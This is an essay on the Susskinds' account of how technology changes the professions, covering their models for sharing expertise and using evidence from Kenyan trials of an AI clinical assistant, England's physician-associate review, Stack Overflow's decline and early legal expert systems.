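# Richard and Daniel Susskind on Producing and Sharing Practical Expertise

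## Practical expertise and the bargain with the professions

*The Future of the Professions* is a book about what happens to doctors, lawyers, teachers and other experts as computers become able to do much of their work. Richard Susskind, a lawyer who has worked on legal technology since 1981, wrote it with his son Daniel, an economist and former adviser in the British prime minister's office. Oxford University Press published the first edition in 2015. For the 2017 paperback, the Susskinds expanded their list of future roles for professionals from twelve to thirteen, adding the "digital security guard". The updated edition of 2022 has a new 48-page preface, but Werse (2022), in *Book Review*, found the body of the text unchanged, so the main arguments date from 2015.

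Richard and Daniel Susskind studied eight fields: health, education, divinity, law, journalism, management consulting, tax and audit, and architecture. Susskind and Susskind (2017) report about a hundred interviews in *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. Some were with traditional professionals and others with people at "the vanguard" who were trying to solve the same problems in other ways. Cases from the vanguard are good evidence that a new way of working is possible, but poor evidence of how common it is. They also come mostly from Britain and America, a limit that Werse points out and the Susskinds concede.

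### What professionals have and other people lack

Scholars have explained the professions in several ways. Functionalists look at what professions do for a society, such as correcting imbalances of knowledge or keeping social order. "Traitists" list the features that make an occupation a profession. More suspicious writers focus on how professions shut others out, and often quote George Bernard Shaw's line about "conspiracies against the laity". In *The Future of the Professions*, a short paper with the same title as their book, Susskind and Susskind (2018) draw on all of these approaches and then trace the professions back to the fact that nobody can know everything. They describe this with the legal philosopher Herbert Hart's phrase, people's "limited understanding" of the world around them.

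Professionals supply the practical expertise that other people lack. The Susskinds use this term for the knowledge, experience, skill and know-how needed to solve the problems people bring to professionals. A tenant with an eviction notice, for example, could find the housing statutes in a library but would still lack the practical ability to tell whether the notice is valid and what to do about it by Friday.

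On this view, the professions are one solution to limited understanding. *The End of (Our) Profession?*, a 2Civility commentary for American lawyers, summarizes the Susskinds as treating trust, reassurance, status, training and regulation as secondary, since nobody would need any of them if laypeople already had the knowledge. Bates (2016), in *Book review the future of the professions including teaching*, objected that public education has social as well as economic functions and shouldn't be judged by the ratio of costs to narrow learning outcomes. This objection is strong for schools, which also look after children and bring them together, but much weaker for tax returns. Bates also noted that the Susskinds acknowledge tacit knowledge, which experts have but cannot put into words, but pass quickly over how anyone would get it into a computer. The Susskinds address this elsewhere in the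 book by arguing that a machine can match experts without copying how they think.

### The grand bargain

The Susskinds call the arrangement between society and the professions the grand bargain. Society gives each profession exclusive rights over certain work, so that only doctors may give some kinds of medical advice and only lawyers some kinds of legal advice. It also grants professionals a fair wage, independence, a large say in their own regulation, and respect. In return, they must offer affordable, accessible, up-to-date and reliable services, maintain their body of knowledge, train newcomers and enforce standards. They must also act in good faith and put their clients' interests ahead of their own. The arrangement makes them gatekeepers who control access to practical expertise as well as supplying it.

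Nobody ever signed this bargain, and Daniel Susskind told Legal Talk Network (2016), an American podcast producer, that it resembles what political theorists call a social contract. He said that its terms vary between professions, that nobody has written them out in full, and that the bargain can be taken as a metaphor. A charge of breach is therefore hard to prove in any strict sense, but the Susskinds can fairly ask whether the public still gets enough back for what it grants.

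The Susskinds think not, and they give four reasons in their lectures and papers. First, the professions are unaffordable to most people. Daniel Susskind said of law, "We've built a Rolls Royce service for a few". Second, they are antiquated. Auditors, for instance, have traditionally checked a sample of a company's transactions and extrapolated to the rest, because no human team could read them all, but the accounting firm PwC intends to examine every transaction with a system called Halo. Third, they are opaque. The Susskinds' example is the British courtroom, with its oak panelling, wigs and arcane procedure, where a visitor might suspect that some of the obscurity is deliberate. Finally, they underperform. Leading firms say that they bring the best of their knowledge to every client, but the Susskinds reply that firms rarely manage it, according to *The Future of the Professions*, Jackson's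 2016 review of the book.

In the book itself, the Susskinds describe six failings of the professions, which Jackson lists as economic, technological, psychological, moral, qualitative and a matter of "scrutability", which is the complaint about opacity. The psychological failing is that when professionals discourage people from looking into their own problems, those people become less able to run their own lives and the balance of power stays the same. The moral failing is that professions control some of the most important services in society, but few people can afford good access to them, even though wider access is now possible.

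These six complaints depend on one another more than a list suggests. The Susskinds use "underperformance" to mean that most people get help that is adequate or good but seldom world class, not that the average doctor is bad. This is bound to be true of any service that relies on the time of scarce experts. It becomes a fault only if someone can copy the best expertise cheaply, and the moral complaint rests on the same condition. So the case against the grand bargain depends largely on whether workable alternatives exist. The charge of unaffordability fits private legal practice better than state schools or tax-funded hospitals, where people pay little at the point of use and scarcity leads to queues.

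### A different question, and two futures

When the Susskinds began work in 2010, they meant to ask, "What is the future of the professions?" They came to think that anyone who asks this assumes the professions have one. In *After the Professions*, the book's last full chapter, they replace it with "How do we share practical expertise in society?" In a print-based industrial society, the standard answer was "through the professions". In an internet-based society there may be other answers, including ways of helping people whose problems never reached a professional. Richard Susskind has long illustrated this point with a story about a power tool manufacturer. Trainers show new executives a picture of a drill, and the executives agree that this is what the company sells. The trainers then show them a picture of a hole in a wall and explain that this is what customers are paying for.

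The Susskinds then describe two futures, both based on technology. In the first, professionals use it to do their traditional work more efficiently. Doctors see patients by video call, architects design more complicated buildings with software, and accountants run harder calculations. In the second, increasingly capable systems take over the work, either on their own or in the hands of people very different from traditional professionals. Economists would say that technology complements professionals in the first future and substitutes for them in the second. The Susskinds expect both to develop in parallel into the medium term and the second to dominate in the long run, through an "incremental transformation".

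A related pair of terms, automation and innovation, describes particular uses of technology. In ABA Journal's *The New Normal*, Richard Susskind gave videoconferencing as an example of automation, since the lawyer still meets the client, and online document production without a lawyer as an example of innovation. In the review essay *Technology and the Professions*, Greenleaf (2017) notes that the distinction is not sharp, because on the Susskinds' own account automation can sometimes be transformative too. Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who has built legal information systems since the 1980s, worries more that professionals may keep working but in unsatisfying and exploited jobs, a possibility to which he thinks the Susskinds pay too little attention.

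In the 2022 preface, by Werse's account, the Susskinds concluded that the technologies adopted so far had "systematized past practices" rather than transformed the professions, and that adoption lagged well behind invention. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, a news report on the anniversary edition of Richard Susskind's *The Future of Law*, has him saying much the same of law in September 2026. He says that firms are for now using AI to optimise legal practice within the existing business model, and that many elite firms privately see it as a way to raise profits under their old pyramid structure. He still holds that in the long run it will let people who are not lawyers handle their own legal affairs. Eleven years after the book, his description of the large law firms therefore matches the first future. This does not refute the long-run forecast, which is difficult to refute because it has no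 date. In 2016 the Susskinds would say only that many professional roles would change in the 2020s. Richard Susskind has since made a more exact forecast, which readers will be able to check, that generative AI will be reliable for most practical purposes by the early 2030s, mostly without human supervision.

### From craft to externalisation

Both futures depend on decomposition, which means breaking professional work into separate tasks. Professionals tend to see their work as a single whole that only someone with their training can do. The Susskinds argue that once somebody splits it up, less qualified people can often do some of the tasks and machines can do others. This is why they object to talk of machines taking "jobs". *The Economist* illustrated its review of the book with a robot wearing a lawyer's wig and a doctor's stethoscope, and the Susskinds reply that no such robot will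 turn up at anyone's desk. Technology changes which tasks professionals do, and for the medium term the Susskinds expect redeployment rather than mass unemployment.

As people break down and reorganise the work, it moves through four stages: craft, standardisation, systematisation and externalisation. Drafting a will shows how the stages differ.

At the craft stage, a solicitor meets a client, asks about her house, savings and children, and writes a will for her alone. Under standardisation, the firm has a checklist of questions and a standard form of will, so the solicitor adapts what colleagues have already worked out. Under systematisation, the firm's staff type the client's answers into software, which selects the clauses, assembles a draft and issues reminders. The client may not notice any change, because the work still happens inside the firm. With externalisation, she no longer needs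 the firm, because she can answer the questions herself on a website and receive a will.

Richard Susskind described an earlier version of the scheme in a 2008 talk, reported in Law Society of Scotland's *The future build your own*. It had five stages: bespoke, standardised, systematised, packaged and commoditised. A firm could leave a packaged service to staff without legal training. By 2017 the Susskinds were using "commoditisation" for the whole movement from craft to externalisation. Greenleaf compared the two versions and found that the older final stage did not include free access or a commons. Both are part of externalisation in the 2015 book, whose diagram divides it into "charge online", "no-charge online" and "commons".

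In the charged form, a company sells the online will service, as the American firm LegalZoom sells document drafting and legal advice. In the free form, a charity or a government department offers the questionnaire free but still owns it and can alter it or take it down. A commons differs from a free service in who controls it, including who has the right to reuse it. The Susskinds compare it to Wikipedia and open-source software, a shared resource that neither the state nor the market owns and controls. Anyone competent could correct the will template, adapt it to the law of another country and publish the result. Bates found the same division in online education among paid courses that carry credit, free mass courses, and open materials that fall under "commons".

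Lawyers have long been sceptical about wills in particular. In 2008 a solicitor wrote to the Law Gazette to dismiss Susskind's forecasts as "utter tosh", recalling the home-made wills he had studied as a trainee and their "invariably disastrous consequences". But the home-made wills that reach a trainee solicitor are likely to be the ones that went wrong, and writing a will unaided is different from answering a lawyer's questions on a screen. Binary Law's *Is the law a can of beans? (reprise)* treats standard wills as something that commoditised services already deliver, and more efficiently. The solicitor's objection still has some force. If the client has a stepchild or a flat abroad, a good solicitor may learn this in conversation, while a website catches it only if its designers thought to ask. Decomposition works when somebody has identified all the tasks, and it is easy to overlook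 the task of noticing unusual facts.

Greenleaf distinguishes three things that he thinks the Susskinds do not always keep separate: information that experts use, such as the law on wills; general representations of their expertise, such as a guide to writing a will; and systems that apply expertise to a single case, such as one that drafts a particular client's will. In 2017, before general-purpose chatbots would attempt a will for anyone who asked, he judged that the information was already largely online, often for free, but that systems applying expertise to single cases had so far changed most professions much less.

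### Producing and sharing

In the book the Susskinds ask how society shares practical expertise. In the 2018 paper they ask how it should "produce and distribute" it, which adds a separate problem. Producing expertise means working out what to do in the first place, through research, practice or learning from past cases, while sharing it means getting it to the person who needs it. The path from craft to externalisation is mostly about sharing. The client on the website may receive clauses that a solicitor devised decades ago, and a million others can use them without using them up. But when Parliament changes inheritance law, somebody has to work out what the clauses should now be. Under the grand bargain that duty falls to the profession, which must keep its knowledge current and train the next generation to do the same, so a society that shares expertise without the professions still has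 to decide who will produce it.

The Susskinds set out seven models for producing and sharing practical expertise: the traditional model, and six alternatives they call the networked experts, para-professional, knowledge engineering, communities of experience, embedded knowledge and machine-generated models.

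## Models in which people supply the expertise

In four of the seven models, the person with a problem relies on other people. In the traditional model, a professional advises a client directly. Networked experts are also professionals, but they find work through an online platform. Para-professionals have less training and use tools to do work that once required a full professional. In communities of experience, people who have faced a problem help others who face it now.

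Greenleaf objects that the Susskinds' scheme mixes producing expertise with distributing it, when one model can capture expertise and another can deliver it. For example, a nurse who consults diagnostic software delivers expertise that the software holds. The objection is fair, and it means many real services belong to more than one model. The labels still help if one asks whose knowledge the recipient relies on.

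### The traditional model

According to *Book Review*, in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, traditional professionals usually work face to face and in real time, and charge for the time they spend. They may use a lot of technology, but each hour of advice still takes an hour of a scarce expert's day. Greenleaf recounts that Richard Susskind, in his earlier book *The End of Lawyers?*, expected such trusted advisers to survive for clients with novel, complex or high-value problems, and also expected far fewer senior barristers. A tenant with an eviction notice has an urgent problem, but not one that is novel or worth much in fees. The other models are mostly attempts to reach people like this tenant.

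### Networked experts

Susskind and Susskind give Doctor on Demand in medicine and Axiom in law as examples of networked experts. These professionals take on work through a platform instead of belonging to one firm, hospital or school. They work more flexibly, often as freelancers. An intermediary may also put together a team for a single client, such as a lawyer, an accountant and an environmental specialist who have never shared an office. It may choose the members by earlier clients' ratings.

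A doctor works as a networked expert when a platform finds them for a patient, whom they may never see again. If a patient's usual doctor calls her by video from the surgery, that doctor is still working in the traditional model.

Platforms can save on offices and travel, fill experts' idle hours, and bring a specialist to a town that has none. They do much less to reduce the main cost, because a doctor working online still sees one patient at a time and needs a licence. This model changes the grand bargain least of the three alternatives in which people supply the expertise.

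Greenleaf calls the use of platforms to assemble teams of professionals the "Uber model" of professional services. He objects that the platform can set prices and push them down while taking a significant share of the fees. The professionals still have to pay for their own training and for access to the information they need, which he compares to providing the taxi.

Clients may welcome lower prices, but somebody has to pay for keeping professionals up to date. A hospital or a large law firm usually pays for this out of its income, whereas a freelancer earning low fees may put it off, and clients would find it hard to notice. This is more likely with a recent graduate, who has little power to bargain with a platform, than with a tax specialist who has few rivals.

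Greenleaf offered this as a risk and had no figures on fees or pay. In 2017 he reported "substantial take-up" of freelance legal work in the United Kingdom, organised both by newcomers such as Axiom and by existing law firms. So the model works commercially, at least in law. Established firms adopted it readily, which suggests that it threatens them less than the word "alternative" implies. Professionals who never join a platform may feel some of the same pressure from websites that rate them, compare their prices or auction their work. The Susskinds mention Avvo in law and ZocDoc in medicine, and describe such systems as early versions.

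### Para-professionals

In the para-professional model, the recipient still consults a person, but one with less advanced training, who relies on procedures and software for the rest. Susskind and Susskind imagine a primary care patient who sees a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor. The nurse has a system like one built at Stanford University, which can tell from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancerous about as accurately as leading dermatologists. Nurses cost less than dermatologists and train faster, so a health service could offer the check to many more people.

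Greenleaf worries about what happens to the people who operate such tools. He foresees "pseudo-lawyers", who have a lawyer's training, formal status and self-image but do repetitive, low-paid work, running and interpreting software that more expert people have developed. He also gives a more hopeful reading, in which grades of expertise replace rigid divisions between professionals and everyone else. His example is the physician associate in Britain's National Health Service, who has less training than a doctor and whom the Susskinds saw as a likely user of diagnostic technology.

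The tools have since been tested on a large scale in Kenya, where clinical officers deliver much of the primary care after three years of study and a year as supervised interns. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied AI Consult, an assistant used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. As the officer fills in the patient's record, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern. The officer makes every decision and can open or ignore a yellow comment, but must acknowledge a red one before going on.

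Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. After a month's settling in, officers with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking a patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than officers without it. These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

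The effect on diagnosis and treatment became clear only after managers pushed officers to use the software. In the first month, officers with the tool made 17% fewer errors in taking histories and 14% fewer in choosing tests. But they made only 6% fewer errors in diagnosis and 4% fewer in treatment, which could have been due to chance, and they left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues who never saw them. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached individual officers and showed them how they ranked against their peers. By the end, officers with the tool left a red warning unresolved in about 20% of visits, against 40% in the other group. They also triggered warnings in fewer visits, 35% compared with 45% at the start, which suggests that they were learning from the tool as well as following its warnings. This is some evidence against Greenleaf's gloomier picture,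 though ten weeks is a short time to gain or lose a skill.

The raters saw only written records, and AI Consult led officers to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately often on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. Visits also became longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, which matters for a model meant to make care cheaper.

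Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide. Korom and colleagues found that people given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got the prescription they wanted.

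Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether better decisions would lead to better health. Their paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reported a randomised trial in the same network, which enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. This time the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, and the language model cost four cents a patient.

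Treatment failures are rare in primary care, so improvements are hard to detect. Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the trial, estimated in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect one. The same report describes the kind of case that averages can hide. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect.

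Both Kenyan studies compared clinical officers who had the tool with clinical officers who did not, and neither compared them with doctors. They therefore support a modest version of the para-professional model, in which a cheap tool improves the recorded decisions of people who are already treating patients. The Susskinds make the stronger claim that a less expert person with a tool can do what once required a more expert one. Whether clinical officers with the tool can match doctors may not be the practical question in Nairobi, since many patients would not see a doctor anyway. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

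### Physician associates in England

England has plenty of doctors by comparison, and the model proved controversial there. In 2015 the health secretary announced 1,000 physician associates for general practice, which then employed fewer than 20. The number in primary care passed 2,000 in 2024, and hospitals employed about 1,600 more by March 2025. Doctors objected, the press reported several deaths involving associates, and the government asked Gillian Leng, a professor and former health official, to investigate.

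Leng (2025), in *The Leng review*, found that the research on safety and effectiveness was limited and mostly poor. In primary care, it provided no compelling evidence that associates were either safe or unsafe. Patients were generally satisfied with associates, but many did not understand the role. Some bereaved families believed that mistaking an associate for a doctor had contributed to a relative's death, and told Leng that they would have sought more help if they had known no doctor was involved. Doctors complained about the time that supervision took, and a health service has to subtract the cost of that time from whatever it saves on salaries.

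Leng recommended keeping the role but renaming it "physician assistant", with a named doctor responsible for each one. Leng also recommended that assistants not see "undifferentiated" patients, those whose problem nobody has yet triaged or diagnosed, except under clearly defined national protocols. This rule would restrict the arrangement in the Susskinds' example, in which the first person to meet the patient is not a doctor. The exception could still allow it, because a protocol is written-down expertise, and good diagnostic software might one day help to define one. For now, the rule reserves for doctors the first assessments that clinical officers in Nairobi do all day.

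The review assessed a workforce rather than a technology, so it offers little evidence about how associates would do with better tools. It offers more about decomposition. Health services had sometimes used associates to cover gaps in doctors' posts without allowing for the associates' shorter training. Leng wrote that if much of a doctor's work does not need a doctor's qualifications, the answer is to reconfigure the roles, not to make a "simplistic replacement". The Susskinds could accept this as written. The number of advanced nurse practitioners in primary care, who are closer to the Susskinds' own example, rose by 73% over about the same decade, so the controversy does not show that English patients reject everyone who is not a doctor.

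The government accepted every recommendation of the Leng Review, as Clinical Services Journal's *Government accepts PA review recommendations* reports. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, thought the recommendations too weak, and complained in *The Leng Review exposes "catastrophic failures in NHS leadership"* (2025) that the NHS had expanded the roles without robust evidence of safety. The associates' union went to court to stop the changes, but in July 2026 a High Court judge refused it permission to proceed, according to Pulse Today's *High Court dismisses PA union's legal challenge over Leng recommendations*. By then the government was consulting on a law to make "assistant" the official title.

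### Communities of experience

A community of experience works without professionals, at least in principle. The Susskinds' example is PatientsLikeMe, an online network where patients compare symptoms and treatments and help one another with problems they might otherwise have taken to a doctor. Greenleaf reports the 2015 book's figure for its membership as 300,000, and the Susskinds put it above 600,000 in their 2018 paper. Membership shows demand but is weak evidence of benefit, since people can join and barely use the network.

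Help of this kind costs the recipient little and is available at any hour. Some of it is also hard to get from a professional. A woman who has taken a drug for two years knows how it affects her sleep and what she tried when her sleep got bad, which her specialist may never have asked about. But she cannot tell from her own case whether her experience is typical, and a patient who recovers may credit the wrong treatment. Greenleaf adds that people who advise on a particular person's situation may be legally liable for the result in a way that the writer of a general article is not.

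Online networks of practitioners and of patients look similar, but the reasons to trust their contributors differ. Doctors who discuss a puzzling case online rely on each other's training, while members of PatientsLikeMe rely on each other's experience of living with the disease. On CrowdMed, people post their symptoms and a crowd of about 2,000 doctors suggests diagnoses. Despite its name, CrowdMed belongs with networked experts, as Greenleaf classifies it, because patients are relying on medical training. It would fit both categories if former patients also helped with the diagnoses.

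*Book Review* gives Wikipedia as an example of a community of experience. Wikipedia partly fits, because anyone may contribute without a qualification, but contributors are supposed to rely on published sources and leave out their own unpublished experience. So although Wikipedia organises volunteers much as PatientsLikeMe does, they supply different material. An article on diabetes, for example, passes on mainly what doctors and researchers have written.

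The Susskinds want problem-solving "in the spirit" of Wikipedia. Greenleaf replies that this spirit depends on particular conditions: contributors must license their work so that others can reuse it on the same terms, elaborate rules settle disputes over edits, and the site is so large that somebody usually spots a mistake. He faults the Susskinds for not asking when a professional field could reproduce these conditions.

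In the United States, at least a dozen services tried to crowdsource legal research. Some copied Wikipedia, and others let users post legal questions for other users to answer with relevant cases and an explanation of their choice. Robert Ambrogi, a legal journalist who had supported the idea, concluded in 2015 that all had failed within a few years for lack of "participation by lawyers". Greenleaf's account of professional habits helps explain why. Writing down what one knows is slow and sometimes risky. Many professionals also see their knowledge as a competitive advantage or would rather have a publisher pay them for it, whereas patients who describe a side effect are not giving away something they could have sold.

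CanLII Connects, a Canadian site, was the exception. Only qualified people may contribute, and the Canadian Legal Information Institute behind it already had a very large number of users for its free research services. Contributors therefore had an audience from the first day, and writing for a site that admits only qualified people can do more for their reputations than an anonymous edit on Wikipedia. In Australia's Northern Territory, 70 legal professionals maintain a law handbook on a similar closed site. Both examples show that lawyers will share under the right conditions. But because both are networks of practitioners, they provide little evidence about whether laypeople could pool what they have learned from their own legal troubles.

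### What happened to Stack Overflow

The best-documented community of this general kind is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers have answered one another's questions since 2008. It is a mixed case because many contributors are professionals, though they answer largely as people who have had the same error themselves. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) takes its count of new questions from the site's public database.

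| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The number of questions peaked at 207,204 in March 2014. In July 2026 there were 1,442, a fall of more than 99%. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

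Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and that a moderators' strike and policy changes followed in 2023. He concludes that nobody can attribute the later fall to AI alone. The site also had a reputation for treating newcomers harshly. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, about half were closed, got no response or were voted down without explanation. Still, the timing suggests that chatbots contributed, since questions fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the next three. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* says that a language model is now the quickest way for a programmer to get unstuck.

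This is a gain for the programmer, but it leaves less for others to use. When someone asked a question on Stack Overflow, the question and its answers stayed public, so other people with the same error could find them. Companies also trained their models on that archive of roughly 24 million questions. A chatbot's answer may be just as good, but it stays in a private conversation. Fewer public questions give volunteers less reason to visit, and with fewer volunteers, new questions are less likely to be answered, which sends still more people to chatbots. PPC Land notes that the archive's latest entries increasingly describe an older generation of tools.

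In the Susskinds' terms, the chatbot shares expertise very well but can weaken the community that produced it. This matters less when the expertise has another source. Programming may be a mild case, because a model can read the manual for a new tool, write some code and run it to see whether it works. But to learn the side effects of a new drug, somebody has to take it and report what happened. If patients asked chatbots instead of each other, those reports might still exist, but in a company's records, where other patients could not read them.

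## Models in which computer systems supply the expertise

In the 1980s, Richard Susskind helped to build a computer system that gave legal advice. Its builders found out what one expert knew and turned it into a program that other people could consult, a method the Susskinds call knowledge engineering. In their embedded knowledge model, designers build expertise into a car, a building or a piece of software, which applies it automatically. In the machine-generated model, the system produces the expertise itself, usually from large amounts of data.

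### Knowledge engineering and the Latent Damage System

The Latent Damage Act 1986 sets time limits for suing over damage that nobody notices at first, such as a crack deep in a building's foundations. Lawyers found this area of law hard. A reviewer of the 1987 practitioners' guide *Richards Butler on Latent Damage* complained that the same facts could lead to nine different time limits.

According to Susskind and Susskind, Phillip Capper, who chaired the law school at Oxford, was the leading expert on the Act. Richard Susskind, who had written his doctorate there on AI and law, worked with Capper to turn this knowledge into a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next question. In *Systems vs. Mindsets*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, Richard Susskind says the tree had more than two million paths. He and Capper published the Latent Damage System in 1988.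 An advertisement from the publisher, Butterworths, titled *Latent Damage Law*, offered it as two floppy disks with a hardback book for £64.50.

The core of the Act is simple enough to work through by hand. Its first section, *Time limits for negligence actions in respect of latent damage*, gives a claimant six years from the date her right to sue arose, which in the example below is the date of the damage. She has three years from the date she learned the relevant facts if that gives her longer. But she cannot sue more than fifteen years after the negligent act.

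Suppose a contractor lays a drain badly beside a house on 1 June 1990. On 1 June 1994, leaking water causes the first hidden cracks in the foundations. The owner's deadline depends on when she discovers the damage.

| Owner learns of the damage and its cause | Six years from the damage | Three years from discovery | Fifteen years from the negligent act | Last date to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 1996 | 1 June 2000 | 1 September 1999 | 1 June 2005 | 1 June 2000 |
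| 1 September 2001 | 1 June 2000 | 1 September 2004 | 1 June 2005 | 1 September 2004 |
| 1 September 2003 | 1 June 2000 | 1 September 2006 | 1 June 2005 | 1 June 2005 |

A program can work this out from only three dates. It takes the later of the six-year and three-year deadlines and caps it at fifteen years. An owner who found the crack in 2006 would be too late, even if she could not have known about it sooner.

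The date of discovery is harder to settle, because a computer cannot work it out from the calendar. Under the Act, the three years start when the owner knows that the damage is serious enough for a reasonable person to sue, what caused it and who was responsible. Her knowledge includes what she could reasonably have found out, alone or with an expert's help. If she saw a hairline crack in 1998 and ignored it, her deadline may depend on whether a reasonable owner would have called a surveyor. In one case in Estates Gazette, the owners of a house accused a firm of valuers of negligence. Their six years ran out in March or April 1990, but they did not start proceedings until 28 June 1991. The claim could survive only if their three years had begun no earlier than late June 1988.

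Butterworths advertised expert systems as able to use the "informal and judgmental knowledge" of experts as well as fixed rules. Richard Susskind was more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems and Law*, a paper based on a 1990 report to the Council of Europe. He wrote that legal expert systems could solve problems only from legal rules, and could not reason from principle, policy or purpose. He also said their proper user was a lawyer or legally informed person who would treat the system as an assistant. By 2018 the Susskinds were describing the Latent Damage System as something for "non-experts", who no longer had to consult a person like Capper. The two descriptions are compatible if the non-expert is a solicitor who doesn't specialise in latent damage, but giving that solicitor a better tool is a much smaller change than letting a homeowner do without a solicitor.

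People worried from the start about reliance on the system. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Reflections on 'How to Think About AI'*, Susskind's doctoral supervisor, Colin Tapper, pointed out that someone might type in a real case and make an expensive mistake because of the answer. Susskind then sought legal advice himself.

### Why tax software succeeded

Most legal expert systems of the period failed. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, argues that the systems said to work were usually unused, over-promoted and little different from checklists. He blames a view of law as a set of rules that technicians could extract and run, which he thinks many lawyers shared in the 1980s. Leith had opposed the approach since that decade and is not neutral. Greenleaf, who built and sold expert systems on copyright and privacy law, gives a milder verdict that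 fits the record better. He says such systems work up to a certain level of complexity and then run into the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

The bottleneck begins with the expert, who has to spend many hours explaining their expertise to the person building the system. Susskind reported in 1990 that few experts had been willing to give up that much paid work. Greenleaf adds that simple if-then statements are fairly easy to write and check, but many legal problems need a more powerful kind of logic, which experts find hard to read.

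A legal expert system has to be updated when the law changes. Litigation Letter's *Meaning of 'knowledge'* reports a House of Lords case, *Haward v Fawcetts*, about what a claimant must know before the three-year limitation period begins. To keep the Latent Damage System current, somebody would have had to work out which of its paths the ruling affected and send out new disks. Claims over hidden damage are probably too rare to cover the cost of that work.

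Susskind and Susskind reported in 2018 that almost 48 million Americans used online tax preparation systems instead of a traditional adviser. Greenleaf accepts that tax software has succeeded, as have systems that draft wills and simple contracts, and attributes this to their large markets, relatively straightforward problems and infrequent updates. The last reason fits tax poorly, because rates and allowances change every year, but a company with millions of customers can hire people to make the changes and charge each customer very little. This suggests that the bottleneck in knowledge engineering is partly financial, and that the method suits common problems, such as tax returns, much better than unusual ones.

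### Embedded knowledge

A homeowner would have had to load the Latent Damage System and answer its questions before it could help, whereas embedded knowledge works without the user requesting it. Susskind and Susskind explain this with Solitaire. Someone playing with real cards can cheat by putting a red five on a red six. On a phone, the card goes back to where it came from, so the player cannot break the rule even if nobody has taught it to her.

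Greenleaf gives the example of a car with a breathalyser that determines whether the engine will start. A driver who kept a breathalyser in the glove compartment would be consulting a system, and could forget to use it or ignore the reading, but she can't do either when the device controls the ignition. Most of the other models require people to ask for advice. Embedded knowledge can help people who don't know they need advice or don't want it, but it also takes away their chance to disagree.

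Solitaire suits this treatment because its rules have no exceptions, whereas traffic law has some. For example, a driver slightly over the alcohol limit may be trying to escape a wildfire. A police officer or a judge could take this into account, but the ignition lock measures only the alcohol in the driver's breath.

In *Automating the Professions*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Frank Pasquale imagines cameras that catch drivers running red lights, with fines debited automatically and no right to appeal. A driver who crossed the line to let an ambulance through would pay the same fine as one looking at a phone. Some traffic lawyers would lose work, and Pasquale thinks the system would make a mockery of due process.

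The problem here is more the lack of an appeal than the camera. A city could keep the automatic fines, let drivers contest them and refund those who had a good reason. A refund can't help a driver whose car would not start in a wildfire, so the car's designers have to allow for emergencies beforehand, perhaps with an override that records each use. But an override makes the rule easier to break. Embedding is therefore safest for rules that have few exceptions, or where people can correct mistakes afterwards.

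Greenleaf doubts that the embedded knowledge model threatens much professional work, and sees it as a more sophisticated version of what engineers have always done. He also points out that embedded knowledge can come from either of the other two computer-based models. Programmers can use knowledge engineering to write the legal alcohol limit into a car's ignition lock. A car might also use machine-generated expertise, learning from thousands of recordings to recognise a drowsy driver. This is the clearest case of the mixing Greenleaf complains about, because embedding describes how expertise reaches people, while the other two labels describe where it comes from.

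### Deep Blue and the AI fallacy

When Richard Susskind was working with Capper, he thought a computer could never beat a world champion at chess. The Susskinds explain that researchers in the 1980s assumed they would have to ask experts how they solved a problem and then program their explanations into a computer. Garry Kasparov could have given them a few tips, but would have attributed the rest to intuition and experience. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov anyway. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, whereas a great human player explores perhaps a hundred in a turn.

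The Susskinds use the term "AI fallacy" for the belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how they think. Rejecting that belief gives them an answer to the problem of tacit knowledge. If a machine can get the same result another way, it doesn't matter that the expert can't describe her method. This argument removes one reason for thinking that a task is beyond machines, but somebody still has to test whether a machine can do it. That is easy in chess, where everyone agrees who won, but harder for a divorce settlement.

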